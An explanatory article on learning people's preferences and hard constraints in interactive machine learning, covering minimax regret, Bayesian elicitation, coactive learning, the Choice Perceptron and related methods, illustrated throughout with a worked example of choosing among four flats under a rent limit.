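# Learning what people want and what they forbid: preference elicitation with constraints in interactive machine learning

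## Preferences, hard constraints and the learning loop

In interactive machine learning, a program learns from a person while that person uses it. The program asks a question or makes a proposal, the person answers or corrects it, and the response changes what the program asks or proposes next. People use such programs to configure cars, plan trips, draw up shift rotas and balance the doses in a course of radiotherapy. In these tasks, a person can give the program both preferences, which are about which of two acceptable options they would rather have, and hard constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable option must meet. For example, someone choosing a home may have a preference for a quieter street over some extra floor space, and a hard constraint that they cannot pay more than 1,500 a month. Learning preferences by asking is called preference elicitation, and learning hard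 constraints from yes or no answers about examples is called constraint acquisition.

Most machine learning works from a fixed set of answers. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million pictures that 48,940 annotators in 167 countries spent more than two years labelling. Researchers then trained image classifiers on the labelled pictures. An interactive learner instead chooses each question based on the answers so far, with the aim of needing far fewer of them.

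### The loop

*VILOD* (2025), which presents a tool for labelling objects in images, describes the cycle in plain terms. The user gives some input, the system updates and shows its results, the user evaluates them and responds, and this goes on until the outcome is good enough. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, write the cycle out as an algorithm for recommending something to a person. The system keeps an estimate of what the person values, and in each round it goes through four steps:

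1. Compute the best option according to the current estimate, and recommend it.
2. Stop if the person is satisfied.
3. Otherwise choose a query, meaning one question to put to the person, and record the answer.
4. Re-estimate what the person values from the answers collected so far.

After a set number of rounds, the system returns the best option according to its final estimate. The number of rounds has to be small because people lose patience.

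*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) shows why the fourth step matters, using the example of a student who wants cheap, unfurnished housing within ten minutes of the university. A system without a model of her preferences looks only for something similar to its last proposal that also meets her last complaint. It shows her a furnished room for 400 francs. She objects to the furniture and gets an unfurnished apartment for 600, which is 14 minutes away. She objects to the distance and gets one for 800 at 7 minutes. When she objects to the price, the system returns to the apartment for 600. It can repeat this cycle forever without showing her the option that suits her best, an unfurnished studio for 600, five minutes away. A system that adds each complaint to a model of her preferences finds the studio after two complaints.

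Active learning, a neighbouring field, also involves choosing good questions. A program selects which examples to have labelled, with the aim of learning an accurate model. It often selects those closest to the boundary between two labels, and Dragone and colleagues point out that such examples can be nearly identical to one another, or of no interest to the person, and so hard to judge. Preference elicitation aims instead for a good decision, which usually takes much less knowledge. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, observe that a person's ranking of impossible options has no direct bearing on the choice, and neither does a precise ranking of options that some other option is already sure to beat. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to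 groups by seeking one lottery (a random draw among outcomes) that every member accepts, without working out any member's full preferences.

### What the system has to learn

A person's preferences over a handful of options could go into a table that records, for every pair, which is at least as good. With c options that table has c² entries, which is hopeless for travel plans or car configurations. The usual remedy is a utility function, a function that scores options so that a higher score means more preferred. The simplest useful kind is linear:

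u(y) = w·φ(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …

Here y is an option, φ(y) lists its features as numbers, and w holds the weight the person puts on each feature. The features can differ from the parts that make up the option. Few car buyers have views about engine models, but many care about fuel consumption, which depends on the engine and several other parts. Once the features are fixed, learning someone's preferences means estimating the weights. Linear utilities are popular partly because of software limitations. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that constraint solvers often cannot handle non-linear utilities, even though methods exist for learning them.

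The feasible set, F, contains the options that meet every hard constraint. A few short rules can define an enormous feasible set without anyone listing its members. Boutilier and colleagues use logical rules such as "if the product has the first part and the second, it cannot have the third". These rules describe what a manufacturer can build, and the system can have them from the start. A budget comes from the person, so the system may have to learn it. Much of the disagreement between approaches arises because researchers have different sources of constraints in mind.

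A soft constraint is a condition that an option may break with a penalty. Viappiani and colleagues define it as a function that gives the degree of violation. Their example is a wish for at least 30 square metres of floor space, with some tolerance. The violation is 0 above 30 square metres, 0.2 × (30 − x) for an area x between 25 and 30, and 1 below 25, so a home of 27 square metres scores 0.6. The system can add up the scores for all the soft constraints and prefer the option with the lowest total, which makes the total a utility function with its sign reversed. Even a home of 10 square metres scores only 1, and enough other merits can make up for that, but no merits can make up for breaking a hard constraint.

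Both kinds of limit can apply to the same quantity. In brachytherapy for cervical cancer, doctors place a radiation source inside the body, and the plan has to irradiate the tumour while sparing the organs around it. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who wants more than 95 per cent of the tumour covered and will not accept less than 90. The clinician would also like the bladder dose to be below 513 centigrays and requires it to be below 601. If plans with 95 per cent coverage are repeatedly near the bladder limit, the clinician may lower the coverage target and look again.

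The general problem is to find the option y* that maximises u(y) over all y in F. Studies differ in which part is unknown. Boutilier and colleagues know F but have only partial information about u. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) takes the reverse case, in which the reward is known and the constraints are not. The constraints there represent human preferences for safe and comfortable driving, so whether to treat something as a preference or a constraint is partly the modeller's choice. Chen and colleagues treat both the weights and the bounds as unknown, and update a probability distribution over each whenever the clinician moves a bound.

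### Four flats

Suppose a person is looking for a flat and cares about two features, space and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. The weight on space is w, the weight on quiet is 1 − w, and the system is not given w. The person cannot pay more than 1,500 a month.

| Flat | Space | Quiet | Rent | Utility | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1,400 | 0.2 + 0.7w | yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1,450 | 0.6 − 0.1w | yes |
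| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,300 | 0.9 − 0.7w | yes |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1,900 | 0.95 | no |

Flat D has the highest utility for every possible w, but it exceeds the rent limit. Among the other three, A is best when w is above 0.5 and C is best when w is below 0.5. B comes second except when w is exactly 0.5, where all three score 0.55.

A system that had the exact value of w but no information about the limit would recommend D to this person every time, and more questions about space and quiet would not change that. A system that had the limit but no information about w could find the right option by asking only whether the person prefers A or C, provided the answer is reliable. Learning w and learning the limit therefore require different questions.

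The usual measure of a recommendation is its regret, the utility of the best option minus the utility of the one recommended. With w at 0.7, A is worth 0.69, B 0.53 and C 0.41, so recommending C has a regret of 0.28. The same calculation gives D, which is not feasible, a regret of −0.26, as if recommending it were better than recommending the best option. Regret makes sense only for recommendations inside the feasible set, and a researcher who does not know that set needs a separate count of violations. Another approach is to include the limit in the definition of utility. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) assumes that every option of highest utility meets all the person's requirements. This assumption fails for the flats unless u also depends on rent.

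### What an answer can reveal

People can respond in many ways, and the ways differ in how much they tell about w and about the limit.

| Kind of answer | Example | About preferences | About constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | "A rather than C" | w is probably above 0.5 | Nothing, if both are within the limit |
| Improvement of a proposal | Shown C, the person changes it to B | B beats C, so again w is probably above 0.5 | B is probably acceptable |
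| Critique | "C is too small" | Space matters to this person | Perhaps a minimum size, perhaps only a wish |
| Yes or no on acceptability | "Is D acceptable?" "No" | Nothing about w | D breaks some rule, which one is open |
| Demonstration | The person signs the lease for A | A is the best of what was available | A is allowed, and D probably is not |
| Free text | "1,900 is over my budget" | Little | The rule concerns rent, and the limit is below 1,900 |

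The most common query asks the person to choose between two options. This is easy to answer because people are usually surer which option they prefer than how much they prefer it. Some systems show up to five options and ask for the best, and a pick from five yields four comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that when the utility is linear and the person makes no mistakes, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one part. Choosing A over C, for example, leaves only the values of w from 0.5 upward.

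Comparisons are unreliable when one of the two options is forbidden. A person asked to choose between A and D may pick D because it is the nicer flat, or A because they can't afford D. D beats A on both features, so it wins for every value of w. Choosing D therefore gives no information about w. Choosing A is worse, because no value of w explains it. A system that can adjust only w has to treat that choice as an error, while one that also allows for hidden limits can treat it as a possible sign of a rent limit. This is why it helps to define a preference as a ranking of acceptable options.

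Jeon and colleagues extend the idea of choice to behaviour that does not look like choosing. An improvement counts as a comparison between the original and the improved version. A demonstration counts as a choice from everything the person could have done, so it gives more information than a single comparison. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has written that larger set down and that the learner may assume the wrong one. A hidden hard constraint can cause this mistake. If such a constraint ruled out D for the person who signed for A, but the system believes D was open to her, it will draw a false conclusion about her tastes or competence.

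A critique can be interpreted in several ways. "Too expensive" may be a filter that removes every flat above some price, and Dragone and colleagues find that critique-based recommenders usually treat it this way. Viappiani and colleagues treat each critique as a soft constraint, so an expensive flat can still be recommended if it is good enough otherwise. Dragone and colleagues instead use critiques to add a feature that the utility function lacked. Only the first interpretation would keep D off the list permanently.

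It is hard to generalise from a yes or no on acceptability. If the person accepts B at 1,450 and rejects D at 1,900, the rent limit may lie anywhere between the two, or the rejection may have nothing to do with rent. Much of the research on constraint acquisition is about how many such questions a system must ask and what form they can take. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) describes the assumed user in this research as someone who knows the problem but cannot express the constraints directly.

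The main advantage of free text is that users can state a rule outright, but a system can misread what they write. Li and colleagues give the example of a film recommender that is testing whether the user wants something from the 1980s. "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that guess and supplies a better one, whereas "I wanted a comedy" adds a requirement without contradicting the guess. A system that misreads such a remark and enforces the wrong rule can permanently exclude good options.

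It also matters whether the system asked for the feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, separates feedback people give on request from feedback they volunteer. It also sorts feedback by whether people intend to evaluate what the system did, instruct it in what to do, or describe something that holds more generally. Constraints belong with the descriptions. When feedback is voluntary, the system may take silence for consent. Silence is weak evidence about a hard limit, since a person who says nothing about the rent may not have looked at it.

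### Two formal models

People are inconsistent, so a learner needs some account of how often an answer will disagree with the underlying utility. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two options' scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(a) − u(b)]))

The number β, which the textbook version sets to 1, describes how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher score. When the two scores are equal, the person picks each option half the time, and the chance of picking the higher-scoring one approaches 1 as the gap widens. With w at 0.7, the gap between A and C is 0.28, so the person picks A 57 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 94 per cent of the time if β is 10.

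The model is also used in training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the basis of the standard reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to score a language model's replies. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether an option is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. This matters for constraints because acceptability is absolute. A person may prefer one flat to another and be unable to take either. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed utility to begin with, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. However large the finite gap in utility between two options, the model still gives the worse one some chance of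 being chosen. If the person refuses D because of its rent and chooses A, the model with w at 0.7 and β at 10 gives that answer a 7 per cent chance and treats it as an unlikely mistake.

The second model is for decisions that unfold step by step, such as driving a car or adjusting a patient's medication. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a problem of this kind in which the learner maximises reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it as the search for a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that solves

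maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

At time t the system is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ, which earns a reward r and incurs costs cᵢ, one for each kind of harm or excess. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The limit on the i-th cost is dᵢ. An engineer can specify a cost function, or it can be a learned score of how much an action counts towards breaking a constraint.

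The letter E in front of the cost stands for an expected value, an average over everything that might happen, so the constraint can allow some breaches. If we treat the choice of a flat as a CMDP with a single step, recommending D has a cost of 1 and recommending any other flat has a cost of 0. With the limit d at 0, the system may never recommend D. With d at 0.1, it may recommend D one time in ten, and a system that maximises utility will do so. For w at 0.7, it recommends A nine times in ten and D once, which raises its average utility from 0.69 to about 0.72. This policy is random, and Kushwaha and colleagues report Eitan Altman's 1999 result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Only the version with d at 0 matches the definition of a hard constraint. For cases where a single breach causes the damage, such as a robot arm exceeding its torque limit, the survey describes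 a stricter rule that the cost must stay within bounds at every step. According to the survey, learners have trouble with such rules and often rely on an external safety filter.

### Where the views part

Researchers differ on how to learn preferences and constraints. Boutilier and colleagues, like Dragone and colleagues, take the constraints as known and ask only about preferences. Constraint acquisition starts from people who can recognise a violation but cannot state the rule, and asks them about examples. Lindner and colleagues look for the best permitted option and need to learn the constraints only as far as that choice requires. Others infer the constraints from demonstrations and comparisons without asking about them, and Li and colleagues let people say in their own words what is wrong with a proposal. These approaches differ on whether a hard constraint is more than a large penalty,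 since a common way to solve a CMDP is to penalise each violation and adjust the size of the penalty, the Lagrange multiplier, until the limit holds. They also differ on whether to enforce a constraint in the scores that the system learns, in the search for an option, or in a check on the finished output. Finally, they differ on how far anyone can rely on people's answers, since people form many of their preferences only while they are choosing.

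## The view that constraints are known and only preferences need asking

Many constraints are known before the program asks a question. A manufacturer has a list of which parts fit together, labour law sets how long staff must rest between shifts, and most travellers can easily state their budget. Preferences are harder to state. Few people could tell a program that they put a weight of 0.7 on space, but most can tell it which of two flats they would rather live in. Researchers who take this view therefore give the program the hard constraints at the start and ask the person only about preferences.

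*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) gives the example of a route planner who has to balance duration, fuel consumption and how well the drivers know the roads. The planner would struggle to put numbers on that balance but can easily compare two routes. The planner doesn't need to be asked whether a route should be connected, because that constraint is already known.

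The view also guarantees a feasible result, however badly the system has estimated the person's weights. A constraint solver is a program that searches for the best option among those that satisfy a set of rules. If it searches only the feasible set F, it cannot return anything outside F. Badly estimated weights may therefore produce a mediocre computer, but not one with incompatible parts.

This works only if the list of rules is complete. For the four flats, the person must have told the system about the limit of 1,500, so that it excludes flat D. Someone who can recognise an unacceptable flat but cannot say what is wrong with it needs another method.

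### Minimax regret

A system that has asked only a few questions still has many possible utility functions to choose from. Boutilier and colleagues collect all the functions that fit the answers so far in a set U. They judge each option by the largest regret it could turn out to have, and recommend the option for which that figure is smallest:

MMR(U) = min over x in F of [ max over u in U and x′ in F of (u(x′) − u(x)) ]

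The formula describes a game in which the system recommends x and an adversary then picks the utility function u and the rival option x′ that make x look as bad as possible. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case loss the system can achieve.

For the flats, U at first contains every w from 0 to 1. The largest regret always falls at one end of that range, so two columns are enough:

| Recommended flat | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = 1 | Worst case |
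|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

The system recommends B, which is never far behind the best flat. The adversary, like the system, must choose from F. If it could pick D, which the person cannot rent, as the rival, B's worst case would rise to 0.45.

Now suppose the system asks "A or C?". If the user answers A, the only values of w left are those for which A is the best flat, so A's worst-case regret drops to 0. The same holds for C. One question therefore reduces the minimax regret from 0.4 to 0. The system then recommends A or C, not B, which was a good choice only while the system had no information about w.

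With three flats, the table can be filled in by hand. For larger problems, Boutilier and colleagues give the adversary a short list of rivals and add to it only when necessary. If the list contains only A, the solver recommends A, with an apparent regret of 0. A second run of the solver finds that C is the rival that gives A the most regret, at 0.7. With C added to the list, the solver recommends B, with a regret of 0.4. No rival gives B a higher regret, so the search stops. This procedure needed seven rivals and half a second on a house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations, and 63 rivals and 15 seconds on a car-rental problem with about 62 billion.

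The researchers then compared ways of choosing questions. Each question asked whether one parameter of the utility function was above a certain value. They suggest presenting it as a choice between a particular car and a lottery that gives the best car with probability q and the worst one otherwise. One strategy always halves the widest remaining range of uncertainty. It has a proven limit on how many questions it needs, but it did poorly because many of its questions were about products that do not exist. A better strategy asks only about parameters that affect the current recommendation or the strongest alternative, both of which are always feasible. On the car-rental problem, it cut the minimax regret from 18 per cent of the best achievable utility to under 2 per cent in 80 questions. This is good evidence that knowing the constraints reduces the number of questions needed as well as preventing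 bad proposals.

However, these tests used simulated users, programs that answered every question correctly according to a known utility function. Eighty questions is also far more than most shoppers would put up with, though the researchers consider even 160 reasonable for high-stakes decisions.

The criterion itself faces older objections. Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced it, could not defend it categorically. Its ranking of two options can change when a third disappears. If somebody else rents C, for example, A and B tie at 0.4, although neither flat has changed. Critics also find it too cautious, since it ranks options by their worst case, however unlikely that is. Boutilier and colleagues reply that the caution matters little when a few more questions can bring the worst case close to zero.

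### Bayesian elicitation

The main alternative is to keep a probability distribution over w. The system starts with a prior, which describes how likely each value of w is before the person has answered anything, and updates it after each answer using a model of human error such as Bradley–Terry. It then recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

If the prior treats all values of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the three affordable flats each have an expected utility of 0.55. The Bayesian system has no reason to favour any of them, whereas minimax regret picks B. Suppose the person now chooses A over C, and β, the consistency parameter of the Bradley–Terry model, is 10. The average value of w rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, and the expected utility of A rises to about 0.71. The system can use the same calculation to value a question before asking it. Either answer to "A or C?"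 raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 0.55 to about 0.71, so the expected value of the question is about 0.16.

The two approaches differ most when the person makes a mistake. After the answer "A", the Bayesian system still gives a probability of about 10 per cent to values of w below 0.5, whereas the regret-based system has ruled them all out. A person whose true w is 0.4 should choose C, but with β at 10 has a 20 per cent chance of choosing A. If they do, the regret-based system recommends A and reports a worst-case regret of 0, although the true regret is 0.14. If it then asks "A or B?" and the person correctly answers B, w must be below 0.5, which contradicts the first answer. U is then empty, and the method cannot continue. A Bayesian system would instead move some of the probability back to values of w below 0.5.

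Boutilier and colleagues object to the Bayesian approach for three reasons. A believable prior over the tastes of a large and varied group of users is hard to construct. Calculating with it requires approximations, which weakens the claim that the method is correct in principle. And a recommendation that is good on average may be very bad for the person who receives it. They report that companies using automated elicitation for procurement objected to this last risk, because they wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be losing, not just a high probability that the loss was small.

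The Bayesian approach also takes a lot of computation. To choose a question, the system has to work out what it would recommend after each possible answer to every question it might ask. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, tested three Bayesian methods, all of which needed a complete list of the options. On problems with 27 and 256 options, the methods made good recommendations but were slow, and they quickly became impractical as the problems grew. A computer shop with hundreds of thousands of possible configurations was far too large for them.

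### Asking about options that a solver builds

In constructive preference elicitation, a solver assembles the options instead of picking them from a list. The approach aims to tolerate mistakes without the heavy computation of Bayesian methods. The solver contains the constraints, and the learner keeps only one or a few estimates of the preference weights.

The method of Teso and colleagues, called SetMargin, chooses questions and estimates weights in a single optimisation. To prepare a question about two options, it looks for two sets of weights and two feasible options together, under these conditions:

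- Under both sets of weights, the option that the person preferred in each earlier question should beat the rejected one by at least a margin μ. The solver may break this condition at a cost, so a wrong answer makes the fit worse without making the problem unsolvable.
- Each new option should beat the other by at least μ under its own set of weights.
- Both options must be in F, with no exceptions.

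The solver maximises μ, while also favouring options that score well under their own weights and weights that are zero for most features, because people usually care a lot about a few things and little about the rest. The published method handles yes-or-no features and quantities that depend on them, such as price, but the same idea applies to the flats. Before any answers, weights that count only space put A ahead of C by 0.7, and weights that count only quiet put C ahead of A by 0.7. The largest possible margin is 0.4 for A and B and 0.3 for B and C, so the method asks "A or C?", the question that settled the matter above.

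SetMargin matched the Bayesian methods in a fraction of the time when simulated users cared about most features. It needed fewer questions than they did when 80 per cent of the true weights were zero. Teso and colleagues also tested it on configuring custom computers, with 16 rules about which parts go together and more than 700,000 valid configurations. SetMargin needed 50 to 70 questions on average to find a configuration within 10 per cent of the best. Showing three or four options at a time reduced the number of rounds, but showing two was best if each pair on the screen is counted as a separate comparison.

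### Letting the person improve the proposal

In some tasks it is easier to change a proposal than to choose between two. Someone looking at a plan of a living room can simply drag the sofa to the window. Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims built coactive learning around this kind of feedback in 2012. In round t the system proposes yₜ, the best option in F under its current weights wₜ. The person returns a version ȳₜ that they like better, which can be far from perfect, and the system updates the weights:

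wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(ȳₜ) − φ(yₜ)

Suppose the current weights are 0.3 for space and 0.7 for quiet, while the person's true weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The system proposes C. The person changes it to B, which has 0.3 more space and 0.3 less quiet. Adding those differences to the current weights gives 0.6 and 0.4. A is the best flat under these new weights, so the system proposes it next, although the person has never mentioned it.

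Regret must fall on average if every improvement closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option. In the example, the move from C to B gains 0.12 out of a possible 0.28, so α is about 0.43. To show this, let w* be the person's true weights and R the maximum length of a feature vector, and start the system's weights at zero.

1. Each update raises the product w*·w by the true utility that the person gained. After T rounds, this product is at least α times the total regret.
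2. The proposal was the best option in F under the current weights, so the improved version cannot score higher under them. This limits how fast the weights can grow. After T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.
3. The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so α times the total regret is at most 2R‖w*‖√T.

Dividing by αT gives the bound:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

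Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. If some improvements fall short of the fraction α, or make things worse, the bound grows by the average shortfall divided by α, so occasional mistakes raise it only slightly.

The bound is informative only over many rounds. For the flats with α at 0.43, it stays above 0.28, the largest regret this person could have, for more than 130 rounds, though the example took only one round. The second step of the argument also depends on the constraints, because it assumes that the person's improved version is in F. If the person "improved" C into D, the current weights might already rank D higher, and the limit on the weights' growth would no longer hold.

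People can find it hard to stay inside F when there are many rules. *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which people struggled with logic puzzles that had only three variables and eight conditions. A travel plan can have dozens of variables. The paper's method asks about one part at a time, such as a single day of the trip, and keeps the rest fixed. The solver rebuilds only that day, which can be exponentially faster than rebuilding the whole plan. However, the method guarantees only that no change to a single part would improve the final plan, so changing two days at once might still make it better. Some features also span several parts, such as a wish to alternate museums and beaches from day to day, and the method ignores some of these links when it rebuilds a part.

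Coactive learning has trouble when the person cares about something that is not among the features. Suppose someone swaps a flat for one with the same space, quiet and rent, but with a balcony. The two have identical feature vectors, so the update adds zero and the system learns nothing. In their survey of constructive methods, Dragone and colleagues describe an algorithm that handles this, the Critiquing Preference Perceptron, which sometimes asks why the person prefers the new version. If the answer is "it has a balcony", the system adds a balcony feature with its own weight and continues as before. It doesn't ask in every round because explaining takes more effort than choosing. The reason they give for allowing new features is that people often discover what matters to them while they look at options, so a list drawn up at the start is likely to have gaps.

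### The Choice Perceptron

For problems in which people cannot easily produce a valid improvement, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, went back to asking for choices but kept the simple update of coactive learning. Their algorithm, the Choice Perceptron, calls the solver twice to prepare a question with two options:

1. Find y₁, the option in F with the highest utility under the current weights.
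2. Find y₂, a different option in F that maximises (1 − γ)u(y₂) + γ‖φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)‖₁.

The last term adds up how far the two options differ on each feature. In round t, γ is 1/t, so only difference counts in the first round, and estimated utility counts more in each later round. If y₁ is A, the system first pairs it with C, the flat least like it. By round 10, with an estimate of 0.7 for w, it would pair A with B, the second-best flat.

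After the choice, the weights move towards the chosen option:

w ← w + η[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

The number η sets the step size. Unlike minimax regret, this update tolerates wrong answers, provided that the person is at least as likely to choose the better option as the worse one. If they choose the better one with probability p, the expected gain from an update, measured by their true utility, is (2p − 1) times the gap between the two options, which is never negative. For someone with w at 0.7 who compares A and C, the expected gain is 0.25 when β is 10 and only 0.04 when β is 1. Careless answers therefore slow the learning but do not, on average, send it in the wrong direction. Dragone and colleagues use this to prove that the expected average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, as in coactive learning, apart from a further term for rounds in which the system is not expected to learn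 anything from the question. Their definition of regret uses the better of the two options shown, so it is more lenient than one based on a single recommendation.

The Choice Perceptron accepts numerical features that would make SetMargin's optimisation too large. One test used trips between ten cities, described by 127 features, a problem SetMargin could not have handled in real time. When the task was to choose a custom computer, the Choice Perceptron beat SetMargin for one group of simulated users. For the other group, it led for about 80 rounds before SetMargin caught up. Showing more options did not always help. In the trip test, four options worked better than three for about 40 rounds and then much worse, probably because the solver was running out of time.

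### Faster and better questions

The solver makes these methods slow when the problem is hard. Defresne and colleagues measured how long the Choice Perceptron takes to prepare a question about delivery routes. It took a quarter of a second with 10 stops and 52 seconds with 20, and it had not finished after five minutes with 100. They therefore prepare 10,000 candidate routes before the person arrives and choose each question from that pool in at most 0.05 seconds.

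Because the system only has to look through a list, it can use a more elaborate rule for choosing questions. Defresne and colleagues keep 25 estimates of the weights. They score each candidate by its average utility across the 25 and by how much its utility varies between them, with variation counting for more at the start. They also group candidates with similar features and take the two options from different groups. On the routing problem, without this grouping, 98 per cent of the questions compared two routes that were nearly alike, and the final regret was 13.5 per cent instead of 0.5.

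The update also differs because it fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers so far. An answer therefore changes the weights a lot if it is surprising, and hardly at all if the current weights already predict it with confidence. The Choice Perceptron takes a full step in both cases.

| Task and method | Final regret | Questions to get below 10% regret | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom computers: SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% |
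| Custom computers: Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| Custom computers: prepared pool | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Routes with 10 stops: Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
| Routes with 10 stops: prepared pool | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

All 20 users in each test were simulated, and "satisfied" means that the simulated user was indifferent between the final recommendation and the true best option. In the test on computers, the new method hardly reduced the number of questions, but it ended with better recommendations. The comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, since Defresne and colleagues left out the computationally intensive tuning of step sizes that the original Choice Perceptron used.

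Using the pool loses part of the guarantee that makes this view attractive, because its candidates are "relaxed", meaning that they may break some of the rules. A route in the pool might not collect the minimum reward. Only the final recommendation comes from a solver that enforces every rule. Using valid computers in the questions made little difference, lowering the final regret from 2.2 to 1.9 per cent. That is reassuring when the rule comes from a manufacturer, because a shopper can say which of two computers they would like even if one of them cannot be built. It is less reassuring when the limit is the person's own, as with flats A and D, and the simulated users had no budgets of this kind.

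*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, improves the questions in another way and tests the result on people. It studies software that explains how to solve a puzzle one step at a time. A Sudoku program can often justify the same digit in several ways. One explanation might use eight filled cells and one rule, and another might use four cells and three rules. The second is shorter, but the researchers consider the first easier to follow. The features of an explanation are the numbers of cells and rules of each type that it uses. Fewer is better for every type, and the system learns how much each type matters to the person.

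When the researchers used the Choice Perceptron for this, y₂ was often no better than y₁ on any feature, so there was no need to ask a person about the pair. Their method, MACHOP, adds a rule called non-domination, which requires y₂ to be better than y₁ on at least one feature, so that every question involves a trade-off.

MACHOP also changes how it measures the difference between two options. It gives feature i the weight

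qᵢ + 2√(log|Q| / Nᵢ)

where |Q| is the number of questions so far, Nᵢ is the number in which the two options differed on feature i, and qᵢ is the share of those in which the person chose the option that did better on it. The formula comes from upper confidence bounds, a technique for deciding when to try something unfamiliar. Suppose that the system has asked 20 questions. A feature that differed in 16 of them and was on the winning side in three quarters gets a weight of about 1.6. A feature that differed in only four and was on the winning side in half gets about 2.2. The next question is therefore more likely to involve the second feature, because the system has learned less about it.

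With simulated users who answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time, MACHOP reduced the average relative regret from 2.0 to 0.4 on Sudoku and from 3.8 to 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles. A relative regret of 2.0 means that the chosen explanation's penalty under the user's preferences was three times that of the best one. These figures also reflect a change in how the system rescales features before each update, so the improvement is not due only to better questions.

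Thirty people then trained both methods on Sudoku. After 10, 30 and 50 answers, they compared each method's explanations with the shortest ones available, on a new 56-step puzzle.

| Answers so far | Preferred MACHOP | Preferred the shortest | Preferred the Choice Perceptron | Preferred the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
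| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

In the remaining cases they had no preference. After 30 answers MACHOP was clearly ahead, and from then on no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. After 10 answers, however, people would have been better off without any learning. MACHOP took between one and three seconds to prepare a question.

This study is the best evidence here that the approach works outside simulation, but it tests only half of the view. Its hard constraints were the rules of Sudoku, which are complete and the same for everybody, so no participant could have had a private limit that the system lacked. The study shows that people can teach a system their preferences through comparisons, but not how often the written constraints in ordinary life are complete.

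### Are linear utilities too simple?

Nearly all of these methods assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. In the flats example, B is not the single best flat for any value of w, yet a sensible person might choose it because A is noisy and C is cramped. No truthful answer to "A or C?" would lead the system to B. The minimax regret would still fall to 0 after the answer, because it is calculated only over the utility functions in U, none of which describes this person.

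The usual reply is that the sum has to be linear in the features, but the features can be almost anything. Suppose we add a third feature, the lower of the two scores for space and quiet. It is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. With weights of 0.25 on space, 0.25 on quiet and 0.5 on the new feature, B scores 0.525 and the other two score 0.375. Similarly, Boutilier and colleagues use a utility function for houses that scores small groups of attributes together. A buyer can then value a large garden and a fence more as a pair, because together they make a pool possible. In principle this form can represent any utility function, but each new group adds parameters to learn and therefore questions to ask. Somebody also has to think of the right groups, which Boutilier and colleagues assume the system has from the start.

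The practical argument for linear utilities is that solvers often cannot handle anything else. Defresne and colleagues point out that their update would also work for a neural network, which could learn far more complicated preferences. But such a model is of little use if no solver can find the option in F that it ranks highest. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* adds that psychological research on decision-making supports linear models, though the paper also lists non-linear models as future work.

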